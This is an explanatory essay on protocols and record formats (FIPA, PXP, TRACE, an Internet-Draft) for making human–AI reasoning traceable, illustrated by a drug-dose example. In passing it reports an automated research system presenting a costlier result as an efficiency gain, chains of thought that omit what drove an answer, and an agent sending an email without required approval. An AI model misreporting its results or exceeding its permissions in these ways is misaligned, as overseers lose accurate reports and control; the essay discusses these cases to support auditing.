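# Communication protocols for traceable reasoning and belief updating between people and AI systems

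## What a traceable exchange would require

A communication protocol for traceable reasoning is a set of fixed rules for an exchange between people and AI systems. The rules specify which messages a participant may send, in what form and order, and what each message commits its sender to. Participants record every statement they rely on and every step from one statement to the next. If an answer later proves wrong, a reader of the record should be able to find the faulty statement, see what depended on it, and correct all of it.

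The AI partner in such an exchange is a language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text how text continues. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a model stores a great deal of information about the world in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that questions can retrieve it. An answer may therefore come from a document the user supplied or from the parameters, and the wording may be the same in either case. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, works through tasks in several steps and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using the web, with little or no human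 oversight.

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that someone in the exchange has put forward. An inference is a step from one or more claims to a further claim. Ordinary sentences often combine several claims and inferences, and a reader who treats such a sentence as one unit can only agree or disagree with all of it. In *TRACE*, a proposed format for recording reasoning, Chang and Chang (2026) analyse the argument that pupils who have music lessons do better in mathematics, so schools should fund music to raise mathematics scores. They separate it into three claims: that music lessons and mathematics scores are correlated, that the lessons cause the higher scores, and that schools should therefore fund music. In their worked example, they provisionally accept the first claim, defer judgement on the second for lack of evidence, and reject the third as it stands.

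Every claim has a provenance, which is the person, document, measurement or model it came from. The term is somewhat broader in computing, where *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, applies it to any information about the entities, activities and people that produced a piece of data. A claim may also have a justification, the recorded claims on which it is said to rest. A participant's degree of belief in a claim is the probability they assign to it. Participants are well calibrated if the claims to which they give probability 0.9 turn out true nine times in ten, and likewise at other levels. A commitment is a claim that a participant has publicly asserted and must defend or withdraw, whatever they privately believe.

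### A dose in six claims

Suppose a clinician works out the dose of an unnamed drug with a language model. The dosing rule is invented, since only the arithmetic matters.

| No. | Claim | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kidney function is normal | Laboratory report |
| 2 | The patient weighs 80 kg | The clinician |
| 3 | The dose is 5 mg per kg when kidney function is normal | A guideline |
| 4 | The dose is 400 mg | Claims 1, 2 and 3 |
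| 5 | No other medicine conflicts | The chart |
| 6 | Give 400 mg | Claims 4 and 5 |

Claim 6 means that 400 mg is the right dose. Someone later reweighs the patient and corrects the weight to 60 kg. The rule now gives 5 × 60 = 300 mg, so the original dose is a third too high. Claim 2 must be withdrawn, along with claims 4 and 6, which depend on it. The laboratory report, the guideline and the chart have not changed, and claims 1, 3 and 5 still hold.

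### Why a transcript is not enough

Most chat systems save the conversation, but a transcript does not separate the statements a conclusion depends on from the small talk around them. In the dosing case, it might contain a first message in which the clinician mentions the patient's weight in passing, a paragraph from the model recommending 400 mg, and, forty messages later, a remark that the patient actually weighs 60 kg. If both parties assumed the patient's kidneys were normal, claim 1 may not appear at all. The remark about 60 kg also leaves the earlier recommendation unchanged, so a colleague who scrolls to it finds 400 mg with no sign that the weight was corrected.

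A careful reader can repair all this by hand when there are only six claims. But an agent's session may run to hundreds of tool calls, file edits and intermediate results, and the repair then takes most of the effort. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, a tool for reviewing such sessions, observe that reviewers seldom read a log from top to bottom. Reviewers start with a reported conclusion and work backwards, asking what supports it, which file holds the evidence, what action produced the file and whether anyone checked it. A chronological log doesn't show these links directly, and reconstructing them takes more work as sessions get longer. The tool adds the links afterwards, as a graph that leads from conclusions to evidence. A program copies the underlying events by fixed rules, but a second AI agent decides which events belong together and what supports what, so Kim and colleagues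 class those groupings and support links as an interpretation. A protocol would instead have the participants declare the links as they go.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what happens without declared links. The AI Scientist, an early automated research system, was asked to make neural network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23 per cent more computation and 18 per cent more time, and the system's report still presented the result as an improvement in efficiency. Independent evaluators had logs of the code that had run and the numbers it produced, but they spent hours working out how the system had reached that claim because the logs did not record the step from the results to the conclusion.

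Practitioners object that timestamped logs are easy to keep and good enough, and that better models will make fewer such mistakes anyway. Rasheed and colleagues reply to the second point that a reader deciding whether to rely on a correct conclusion still has to know which source supports it. That seems right, and it also applies to the 400 mg dose, which was calculated correctly on the day. Their reply on logs is weaker than it looks. They want a graph that stores the reasoning steps, but if the model writes those steps after reaching its answer, the graph may not show the real cause of the answer any better than the log did. The graph does give the reader a specific step to challenge, which the log does not.

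### The four demands

The proposal comes down to four demands: record every claim, link it to its reasons, check the links, and carry corrections through.

A traceable exchange has to be recorded as it happens. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that if provenance wasn't stored when an agent acted, an auditor can inspect only the memory's present contents, not how the action came about. The claims also have to be definite enough to test. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) borrow a principle from financial and other assurance work, where an auditor first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. They define a claim about an agent as auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the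 matter and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition. A claim that does may still be undecidable if a required record is missing. A record also deserves only as much trust as the people or programs that could write or alter it. In the dosing case, a laboratory supports claim 1, but claim 2 rests only on the clinician's word.

Rasheed and colleagues measure linking by provenance coverage, the share of claims that have a complete path back to their sources. The six claims in the table score 6/6. Deleting the entry that shows where the weight came from would break the paths for claims 2, 4 and 6, lowering the score to 3/6. Formats for such records usually also include the type of each link, such as whether a source supports or contradicts a claim.

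A claim can cite a source that does not support it. If the guideline cited for claim 3 concerned a different drug, coverage would still be perfect. Rasheed and colleagues therefore add provenance soundness, the share of citations in which the source supports the claim, which here would fall from 4/4 to 3/4. Inferences need the same scrutiny. The step to claim 4 is a multiplication that anyone can redo. The step to claim 6 is looser than it appears, because a correct dose and the absence of a conflict do not show that this patient should have the drug at all. The table is missing a premise to establish that, and a checker should ask for it.

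Retraction here means carrying a correction through, by withdrawing a claim and then finding every claim that rested on it. Research on truth maintenance, which goes back to the 1970s, treats this as bookkeeping that a program can do. The program also has to leave unaffected claims in place. If it discarded all six claims when the weight changed, the clinician would have to go back to the laboratory unnecessarily. Rasheed and colleagues also propose measuring the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports and the time an expert needs to verify a claim. None of their four measures covers retraction, so a record could score perfectly on the day of the first calculation and still show 400 mg after the second weighing.

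### Why the proposal comes now

For a long time, people used language models much like search engines and judged the results themselves. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that this is changing. They call a system an epistemic agent if it pursues knowledge and understanding without sustained human input and its actions change the information others rely on. They expect such systems to act as scientists, journalists, archivists and teachers, and cite an estimate that AI already writes about 9 per cent of published US news articles in whole or in part. Nobody can check everything personally, so everyone relies on what others tell them. Institutions such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty help make it reasonable to rely on human experts, but agents that get their information from other agents have no settled equivalent.

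As part of their answer, Marchal and colleagues propose that an agent should provide a "justificatory audit trail" for its claims. On request, it should set out the evidence for a conclusion, how it reached that conclusion, which tools it used and what criteria it used to vet its sources. It could also be made to show how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold. In the dose example, it would state that 400 mg no longer holds if the weight or the kidney result changes. They compare the audit trail to the methods section of a scientific paper. Its purpose is to make conclusions falsifiable, since readers can refute a conclusion only if they can see what supports it.

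Their argument is normative, and they offer no experiment to show that audit trails improve anyone's judgement. They concede that detailed explanations burden readers and can produce misplaced confidence, and that much depends on future advances in understanding models' inner workings. The economic argument is perhaps more immediate. Kim and colleagues and Rasheed and colleagues separately argue that agents now produce reports and code so quickly that the time needed to check them limits how fast work gets done.

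Complete protocols already exist as written specifications. *SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology* (Kapusta, 2025) specifies a formal language in which a model declares its reasoning and states its confidence, and the human partner can direct what the model attends to. Its evidence is sample dialogues with models that were given the grammar. These show that a model can follow the format, but not that anyone made better decisions as a result. Chang and Chang state explicitly that their contribution is a format, not a performance result. They compare it to a flight recorder, which does not fly the aircraft but is needed to analyse an accident.

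### Four meanings of "enforce"

Saying that a protocol enforces traceable reasoning can mean at least four things, and a system might provide any one of them without the others.

A traceable exchange can require the system to reject malformed messages. In Chang and Chang's design, a service checks each submitted record against the agreed format. If a required part is missing, the service rejects the record, names the violated rule and stores nothing. Under such a rule, the model could not submit "give 400 mg" with the space for reasons left empty, though it could still give bad reasons in the proper form.

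Enforcement can also apply to actions, through a gate that blocks an action until a required record exists and passes a check. Chang and Chang's principle is "no durable state change without a TRACE record", which covers storing a memory as well as clearing a plan. In a hospital, the gate might be in the ordering system, which would release the drug only once an approved record supported claim 6. A hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues shows how a gate differs from good logging. A firm's policy requires a person to approve a formal permission before each external email with an attachment is sent. An agent sends one after only a confirmation in its chat window, and the mail gateway delivers it and logs the delivery. The logs later prove the breach, but the gateway would have blocked the email if it had checked for the permission before delivery, as Zhao and colleagues recommend.

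A more ambitious meaning of traceability requires the record to show the real reasons for an answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer, and experiments have found chains of thought that leave out factors that influenced it. If the model had produced 400 mg because that figure is common in its training text, and then listed claims 1 to 3 as its grounds, the table would look the same. Marchal and colleagues want trails that rule this out. *Auditable Model Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, 2026), a draft technical specification, has a narrower aim: a public record that a reviewer can inspect without access to the model's private processing. The human's reasons can be missing from the record too. Zhao and colleagues note that no log shows what the person who clicked "approve" had understood.

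Finally, a protocol might be meant to ensure that beliefs change as they should. Marchal and colleagues ask whether an agent that learns there is a new pope will also revise its beliefs about the Catholic Church's views on particular issues. After the second weighing, the record may show 300 mg while the clinician still has 400 mg in mind, or while the model keeps using the 80 kg from earlier in the conversation. Enforcement in this sense would require both the clinician and the model to revise their beliefs by the right amount. If the clinician only partly trusts the new scale, they should become less confident in 80 kg, and therefore in 400 mg, but their confidence in either shouldn't fall to zero.

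## Rules for messages: what each turn declares

Before a system can reject a malformed message, its designers have to decide what a well-formed one looks like and what a participant commits to by sending it. Computer scientists faced these questions in the 1990s, when they wanted programs from different makers to exchange information and make agreements without a human intermediary. They developed agent communication languages, in which each message has a type as well as content. The content might be that the dose is 400 mg, and the receiving program can use the type to determine whether the sender is stating this, asking about it or requesting that someone make it so.

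### Messages defined by belief

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, KQML, came out of a US Defense Department research programme. Its basic message type for statements is "tell". According to *Basic informative performatives*, a page of the language's definitions, a sender uses "tell" to indicate that the content is in its virtual knowledge base, meaning the sentences it treats as true, however it stores them. "Achieve", a type of request, is defined as the sender wanting the recipient to want to make a sentence true.

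The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, later published a standard with a formal definition for each of 22 message types. In FIPA (2002), a sender i may "inform" a receiver j of a claim φ under these conditions:

Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. So the model may inform the clinician that the dose is 400 mg if it believes this and does not think the clinician already has a belief or leaning about it. The message is meant to lead the clinician to believe it too.

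When the clinician reweighs the patient, "inform" is no longer the right type, because the clinician knows that the model is working with 80 kg. FIPA has a separate type, "disconfirm", for a sender who believes a claim is false and thinks the receiver believes it or leans towards it. The message is meant to make the receiver believe that the claim is false. Whether it does depends on how far the receiver trusts the sender, so the standard can't ensure that the model makes the correction the clinician wants.

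It also assumes that agents are honest. A footnote to the related "confirm" message in FIPA (2000) says that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but that those cases are outside the specification's scope.

### From beliefs to public commitments

In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. A standard is of little use unless someone can tell which party broke the rules when an exchange goes wrong. Suppose a program reports that it is raining. An inspector could look for rain in a list named "beliefs", but most programs have no such list, and two programs with identical lists can still behave differently because the rest of their code differs. Without a list, the designer can claim whatever beliefs are convenient. Compliance then depends on the documentation, so a programmer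 could meet the standard by adding a comment that the program is correct.

Singh also found the definitions too narrow for ordinary business. A seller may want to close a negotiation by repeating "so the price is $5", but under the definitions the seller cannot "inform" the buyer of a price the buyer already knows.

His objection applies at least as strongly to language models, which have billions of parameters and no list of beliefs. He proposed instead to define a message by what it publicly obliges the sender to do. A bidder at an auction owes the price whether or not they meant to pay. A protocol for selling could likewise require the seller to answer requests for quotes, to give every buyer the same price within a given period, and to honour a quote if the buyer accepts in time. Anyone with the messages can check all three without seeing the seller's software. In later lecture slides,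 *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) recommends dropping the fixed list of message types, because a standard meaning rarely fits a particular application and developers end up adding their own undocumented meanings. He would have developers define message types for each application in terms of commitments.

Philosophers had already worked out such rules for human argument. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin gave each party to a dialogue a commitment store, a running list of the statements that party is committed to. Asserting a statement adds it to the list, and retracting the statement removes it. In one of Hamblin's systems, a party asked "why?" about a statement must deny it, withdraw it or give grounds from which it follows. *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, builds on this by describing dialogue games whose rules set which moves are allowed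 and how each move changes the players' commitments. It distinguishes assertions, which a speaker must defend on request, from concessions, which a speaker lets the other side use without having to defend them.

In the dosing case, the model asserts that the dose is 400 mg. If the clinician asks why, the model must give the weight, the kidney result and the dosing rule, or withdraw the dose. The clinician asserts the weight. The model has never seen the patient, so it only concedes the weight, which means it may use the weight in its calculation but the clinician answers any question about the scale. A program can check from the messages alone whether both have met these obligations, but a model can meet all of them even if it reached its answer in some other way.

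### A protocol with four tags

The rules so far govern single statements. In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) designed PXP, a protocol for whole exchanges about a case, such as an X-ray image, on which both parties can offer a prediction and an explanation. They took their aim from Donald Michie, who in 1988 classified machine-learning systems by how well they communicate. A weak system only improves at its task, a strong one can also convey what it has learned in a form people understand, and an ultra-strong one can teach people to perform better. Michie considered only what the machine conveys to the person. Baskar and colleagues also asked whether the machine can use what the person tells it, and they call the combination two-way intelligibility.

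Every message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The opening message is tagged INIT. After that, each party compares the prediction and explanation it has received with its own and tags its reply according to the result.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REFUTE or REVISE |
| Predictions differ | REFUTE or REVISE | REJECT |

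If only the prediction or only the explanation agrees, the receiver tries to learn from the message. If its updated prediction and explanation both agree with what it received, it sends them with the tag REVISE. Otherwise, it sends REFUTE. A party can end the session with a closing message, and a limit on repeated tags prevents the parties from refuting each other forever. Baskar and colleagues prove that every session then ends if the parties are compatible, meaning that they always reach the same verdict on whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Without this condition, a session can loop.

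Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, implemented the design in software, with a language model as one of the two parties. The model sends the first message, and a scheduler alternates turns between the parties. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of agent communication protocols, points out that the parties never write to each other directly. Each writes to a shared database, and the scheduler passes the message on from there.

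The session stops when both parties' latest messages carry RATIFY, when either party sends REJECT, or when they reach a maximum number of messages. Mestha and colleagues changed the rules so that a party may send REJECT only after a set number of messages. Until then, it answers complete disagreement with REFUTE or REVISE. They also relaxed the condition for REVISE, so that the sender only needs to have changed its prediction or explanation since its previous message, even if the two sides still disagree.

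The tags then determine whether a session is intelligible. A session is one-way intelligible for a party that sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT, and two-way intelligible if this is true of both parties. It is strongly intelligible for a party if every tag that party sends after the opening message is RATIFY or REVISE, and ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one of those tags is also REVISE. The reasoning is that someone who ratifies a message, or changes their mind because of it, must have been able to follow it.

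### The 400 mg dose as a session

Suppose the model opens with a dose of 400 mg because the patient weighs 80 kg, has normal kidney function and needs 5 mg per kg. The clinician has just reweighed the patient and replies with 300 mg, based on 60 kg. The clinician's prediction and explanation both differ from the model's. The table labels this case REJECT, but this early in the session the software changes the tag to REFUTE. The model recalculates and sends 300 mg with the corrected weight, tagged REVISE. The clinician sends RATIFY, the model sends RATIFY, and the session stops after five messages.

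This session is two-way intelligible. Its intelligibility is ultra-strong for the model, which sent REVISE and then RATIFY, but not even strong for the clinician, who began with REFUTE.

The REFUTE tag here covers the whole explanation, even though the clinician accepted the dosing rule and the kidney result and disputed only the weight. Another clinician might count the explanations as agreeing because both sides used the same method, and send REFUTE because of the dose alone, so the tag doesn't show where the disagreement is. A reader can find that detail in the text of the explanations, but a program could find it only if the parties tagged each claim separately.

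### What the experiments found

Mestha and colleagues tested the software on two tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. Each task had 20 sessions of at most 10 messages. In the X-ray task, the model had to diagnose up to five diseases from an image and write a report, and a database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports stood in for the human. In the drug task, the model proposed and explained a way to synthesise a small molecule, and a chemist who co-authored the paper responded. The X-ray results are medians of five runs. Two other chemists also did 20 drug sessions each. Chemist 1 knew less about chemistry than chemist 2 but more about computing.

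| Share of sessions | X-ray database | Co-author chemist | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 95% | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Strong for the human side | 20% | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong for the model | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Ultra-strong for the model | 75% | 50% | 40% | 55% |

The figures in the top row are high partly because the criterion is easy to meet. Each side has to send only one RATIFY or REVISE, as long as neither sends REJECT. The co-author chemist and the model agreed within three messages in 8 of 20 sessions, and after some refuting and revising in another 7. Those 7 are more encouraging because they show that the model could use objections written in ordinary language. The gap between the two other chemists probably means little. Mestha and colleagues attribute it to chance, since the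 model can propose very different syntheses for the same molecule in different runs.

People may have learned from the model despite the row of zeros. The X-ray database could not change, so it could never revise. The chemists could, but if a chemist refuted a first proposal and later accepted a better argument, the REFUTE would stay on the record and rule out strong intelligibility, and therefore ultra-strong as well. Mestha and colleagues do not report how often this happened. In their published procedure, the software decides whether the human side has changed its mind by comparing the current reply with the previous one. The first reply has no previous one, so the software compares it with itself and can never tag it REVISE. The chemists chose their own tags, so this did not affect them, but wherever the software picked the tag, an ultra-strong session was almost impossible.

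Baskar and colleagues had suggested a more forgiving definition that applies to a whole set of sessions. The system is ultra-strong for a person if every session is one-way intelligible for them and they revise at least once. A chemist who refuted first and revised later would count under that definition. The zeros also change what the row above them means. If no strong session contains a REVISE, the human side sent only RATIFY in all of them, starting with its first reply. The 60 per cent for chemist 1 is therefore the share of sessions in which that chemist accepted the model's opening proposal.

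In the runs with the database, the model's accuracy on test cases rose as sessions got longer, but the model adopted only corrections that also improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Nobody applied that check in the sessions with the two other chemists, and Mestha and colleagues found that the model could then adopt a correction without getting any better at the task. They did not run the same tasks as free conversation, so the results cannot show how much the protocol itself contributed.

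### Agreement and truth

Suppose the clinician's second scale was faulty and the patient does weigh 80 kg. The session would still produce the same five tags and end at 300 mg, a quarter below the correct dose. A model that accepts any objection will get the same tags as one that recognises a good objection. Baskar and colleagues prove a link between agreement and truth only for a special case. If a session between compatible parties ends in consensus, and one party already has the right answer from an infallible source, which they call an oracle, both parties are right. A recently calibrated hospital scale comes close to such a source for the patient's weight, but many questions people ask language models have no comparable source.

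REFUTE is also ambiguous. Someone may refute a mathematical proof because they found a faulty step or because they didn't understand it. Baskar and colleagues apply their definitions to an earlier study in which a radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 possible Covid X-rays. They count 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections, and only the 17 ratifications qualify as intelligible. Yet the radiologist objected to one explanation because it didn't mention a cloudy area in the upper right lung, which suggests that the radiologist had understood it. Their starting axioms do treat refutation as a sign that an explanation was intelligible, but their definition based on tags is stricter because a tag alone cannot show why someone refuted.

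The comparison behind each tag can also be wrong. In the X-ray task, an equality check compared the diagnoses, but a second language model judged whether two reports were consistent. If the model missed a contradiction, the session wrongly received a RATIFY tag. An outsider can repeat the model's judgement from the stored messages, which partly meets Singh's demand for rules that others can check. The chemists assigned their tags using their own judgement, which nobody can rerun.

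### Longer use, and two further designs

The best evidence that people can work under such rules comes from PEIRS, an older and simpler system from the early 1990s that helped a pathologist interpret laboratory results. It displayed the rules behind each conclusion, and the pathologist either accepted the conclusion or corrected it. After a correction, the program had to add or change a rule. In PXP terms, the correction was a refutation and the rule change was a revision. According to Baskar and colleagues, PEIRS grew from about 200 rules to 950 over some 120 working days, through corrections from a pathologist who had no programming skills. Its conclusion and its explanation were then both right about 92 per cent of the time, and it interpreted around 500 reports a day. A commercial system built on the same method was still handling about 8,000 reports a day in 2022.

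In PEIRS, the explanation consisted of the rules that had produced the conclusion, so a pathologist who corrected the explanation also corrected the program. A language model writes its explanation as further text, and revising it does not change the model's parameters. The correction lasts only while it remains in the text the model is working from, so the model may repeat the mistake in the next session.

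Kapusta's SynLang would put more into each message than PXP does, though so far it is supported only by sample dialogues. The model first outlines its reasoning, then explains individual factors in detail at a second level. SynLang messages also state a confidence level, which PXP has no place for. The proposal also divides authority between person and model, using numbers described in the caption as arbitrary.

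*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a more recent design, directly addresses the problem that two parties can agree on something false. The model tries to convince a human reviewer of one fixed statement. The reviewer always begins with a challenge, applies a prescribed check to each answer, and then accepts, rejects or asks again. Rounds are limited because people get tired, and requests for clarification count towards the limit. A malformed or overlong message from the model results in rejection. Running out of rounds before the reviewer reaches a verdict also results in rejection, so the model gains nothing by wearing the reviewer down. In PXP, by contrast, a session that reaches its tenth message stops without a verdict.

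The statement and the records it refers to must also stay the same throughout the review. If a nurse corrects the patient's weight to 60 kg while the clinician is reviewing "give 400 mg", the clinician has to start a new review with the corrected weight. How much protection the review offers depends on the prescribed check. A clinician who only has to redo the multiplication will always accept 400 mg calculated from a wrong weight, but one who has to compare the weight with the latest reading will catch the error.

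## What the record contains

A clinician who has to restart a review whenever the patient's weight changes needs a record that keeps each entry as it was when someone relied on it and shows whether a newer one exists. Two designs from the summer of 2026 do this in different ways. Chang and Chang's TRACE puts a whole argument and the verdict on it into one large record, while a draft protocol by an independent researcher splits the same material into small entries that link to one another. Both build on older work on what an argument consists of.

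### The parts of an argument

In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts. His example is about a man called Harry, but the dose example from the earlier sections fits the same scheme.

| Part | Toulmin's example | The dose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The dose is 400 mg |
| Grounds | He was born in Bermuda | 80 kg, normal kidney function |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda generally are | 5 mg per kg if kidney function is normal |
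| Backing | The nationality statutes | The guideline |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Unless both parents were foreigners | Unless the kidney result is out of date |

People usually state only the claim and the grounds. Omitting the warrant causes the most trouble, because a reader who accepts the weight but doubts the dose must be doubting the dosing rule, and can't challenge that rule if nobody wrote it down. The boundaries between the parts are also partly a matter of choice. The table of six claims in the first section listed the dosing rule as a premise alongside the weight, which is just as defensible as treating it as a warrant.

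The Argument Interchange Format, which dates from 2006, made such analyses readable by computers. It stores an argument as a graph in which some nodes hold statements and others hold the kind of step that connects them. Researchers have used it to build software tools and collections of analysed arguments. A file in this format could show that 400 mg follows from the weight, the kidney result and the rule. Chang and Chang wanted the file to also show whether anyone had tested the argument, what the test found and what would change the result.

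### TRACE: the argument and its verdict together

A TRACE record is written in JSON, a common text format made up of named fields. Version 1.0 lists 33 fields in five main groups, plus ten more for claims about cause and effect.

| Group | What it stores | For "the dose is 400 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The claim, its kind and the kind of reasoning behind it | Factual, reached by deduction |
| Anatomy | Premises, warrants, exceptions and who supplied each part | 80 kg, normal kidney function, 5 mg per kg |
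| Evidence and objections | Sources, their credibility, criticisms | Laboratory report, clinician's word, guideline; no objections |
| Outcome | Verdict, failed checks, missing evidence, suggested repair, cost | Accept; nothing failed or missing |
| Infrastructure | Versions, writing program, provenance, revisions, resulting actions | First version; no action yet |

The anatomy fields mark each part of the argument as stated, elicited, reconstructed, absent or contradicted. Suppose the clinician types only "80 kg, so 400 mg". The software can work out that this assumes 5 mg per kg, but it has to mark the rule as reconstructed. If the clinician confirms the rule when asked, the mark changes to elicited. Without these marks, reasons supplied only by the software would appear in the record as the clinician's.

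The verdict is one of accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject. A defer verdict should name the evidence that would settle the matter. Chang and Chang illustrate this with a simulated flood rescue that uses made-up scores. Prediction software gives a boat route a success score of 0.92, but the same record shows that conditions are unlike those the software can reliably predict. The verdict is defer, and the missing evidence is a current view of the channel. A drone then finds debris blocking the way. The system writes a new record that rejects the route and links to the old one, and the boat takes a different route, which has its own record.

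The dosing correction would work the same way. After the second weighing, the software leaves the first record unchanged and adds a new version of the claim that the dose is 400 mg. The new version has the verdict "reject", the 60 kg reading as evidence and a link to the first version. A separate record supports 300 mg. An investigator can then see that 400 mg was wrong and that it followed from what the clinician knew that morning. Engineers call a history that is only ever added to "append-only".

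Chang and Chang set out what users of a record can rely on. A stored record never changes. It includes the versions of the format and the scoring policy it was written under. It also contains everything needed to act on the verdict, so users do not need access to the program that wrote it. Users can trace each field to the step and inputs that produced it.

A system that acts on records, such as a hospital's ordering system, has four duties. It must declare which versions it supports and refuse the others. It must not act on a record that is incomplete or unreadable. It must decide under its own rules what a verdict permits, because a verdict accepting the arithmetic does not authorise anyone to give the drug. For the same record, a hospital could require a second signature while a training simulator proceeded without one. Finally, the system must add its own action to the record. If records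 can never change, each action must create a new version.

TRACE has no performance results yet, and Chang and Chang leave the main experiment, a "closed-loop evaluation", to future work. It would give two identical agents the same stream of tasks for several weeks, letting one store memories only through TRACE and the other store them freely. If the TRACE agent did no better, they write, the format would be "an archive, not an instrument". They also say that having a model write the whole record in one go would be a cheaper alternative to their eight-stage procedure for filling in the fields. If that works as well at similar cost, they accept that the stages are unjustified.

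Chang and Chang's procedure also relies on language models for much of the work, although they argue at length that such models do not really reason. They reply that the fields turn unreliable output into something others can check. This is true for arithmetic and missing premises, but less so for evidence, as they concede: "Gates verify field consistency, not field truth." If a model invented a laboratory report and entered it correctly, the entry would pass any check limited to the record.

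### Seven kinds of entry

*Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, 2026) describes a design for a shared record for AI systems from different makers. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is version 00, has one author, and expires in February 2027. It has no standing as a standard, and in its usual notice, the IETF says to cite such drafts only as "work in progress".

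Each entry has one of seven types. CLAIM makes a statement, EVIDENCE offers support, OBJECTION challenges an entry, REVISION replaces a position, and DECISION records an outcome. FAILURE reports that processing could not finish, and TERMINATION records how the exchange ended, such as completed or deadlocked. The last two types let readers tell an interrupted exchange from a finished one.

An entry can refer to earlier entries and label each reference as "supports", "objects-to", "revises", "supersedes", "considers" or "decides". The table shows one way to write the dosing case. It leaves out the kidney result, the guideline and the check for other medicines.

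| Entry | Type | Content | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | CLAIM | The patient weighs 80 kg | |
| B | CLAIM | The dose is 400 mg | |
| C | EVIDENCE | 5 × 80 = 400, calculated by the model | Supports B, considers A |
| D | DECISION | Give 400 mg | Decides B, considers C |
| E | REVISION | The patient weighs 60 kg | Revises A |
| F | REVISION | The dose is 300 mg | Revises B |
| G | EVIDENCE | 5 × 60 = 300, calculated by the model | Supports F, considers E |
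| H | DECISION | Give 300 mg | Decides F, considers G, supersedes D |

The calculation comes after the dose because supporting evidence has to refer to the claim it supports, and references can only point to earlier entries. The order of the entries therefore doesn't show the order in which the model worked. There is also no label that means "depends on". Entry C uses "considers" for the weight, but the same label would fit a weight that the model had looked at and ignored. A program searching for everything that depended on the 80 kg weight would have to guess whether each entry labeled this way had used it.

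Every EVIDENCE entry must also include its provenance, as one of four classes: an observation confirmed by an execution log, evidence from an outside source, analysis by a participant's model, or a hypothesis. Mashayekhi forbids presenting a model's own figures as independent measurements. This would prevent a model from presenting a guessed weight as a reading, if it labels its output accurately. The classes are rather coarse for the dosing case, because a laboratory report and a clinician's statement would probably both count as outside evidence, although the laboratory report is the stronger source.

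Suppose a pharmacist objects to entry B because the weight is a year old, and marks the objection as blocking. A final decision may not hide an unresolved blocking objection that a checker can reach from it, and a majority vote cannot override the objection. But entries refer only to earlier entries. The objection and decision D both refer to B, so a checker starting from D can't reach the objection unless D cites it. Read literally, the rule lets the clinician close the case by not citing the objection. Mashayekhi also allows a checker to start from a set of the latest entries, which solves the problem if the set includes the objection.

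Mashayekhi candidly describes the evidence for the design, which is thin. One exchange between different AI systems completed all twelve rounds, but a stress test that carried the full history stopped at round two. The public test suite has 15 cases for a single implementation.

### What a hash proves

In Mashayekhi's design, software computes each entry's identifier from its content with SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into a 64-character string. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. If someone changes 80 to 60 in entry A, the content no longer matches the identifier.

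Each entry's identifier is a hash of its content and its references. Someone who changed A would therefore change its identifier, and would have to update the references in C and E, then those in D, G and H, which refer to C and E. A hospital that controls the whole store could do this in moments. But if a pharmacy had kept a copy of H's original identifier, the rewritten H would not match it. Hashing therefore protects best against tampering by the record's owner when someone else holds at least one recent identifier.

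The hash is computed from exact characters, so both sides must write the same content identically. A stray space or a different order of fields changes the result. The first version of *The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, did not say how to compute the hash. The second version corrected this after Clifford found that Clifford's own programs had been using two rules whose results never matched. Mashayekhi avoids one common source of mismatches by banning decimal numbers. A weight of 82.5 kg must be written as 82,500 grams or as text, and a degree of belief of 0.9 must be written as, for example, 90 per cent.

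A matching hash does not show that an entry is true, that its source is honest, or that the record is complete. A wrong weight from a faulty scale still gets a valid identifier, and a model can hash an invented laboratory report as easily as a real one. Clifford points out that even a timestamp from an independent authority, which is stronger evidence than a hash the system computed itself, does not show that the record is complete. The timestamp fixes the content and the time, but the system could have produced a second, less favorable record and discarded it.

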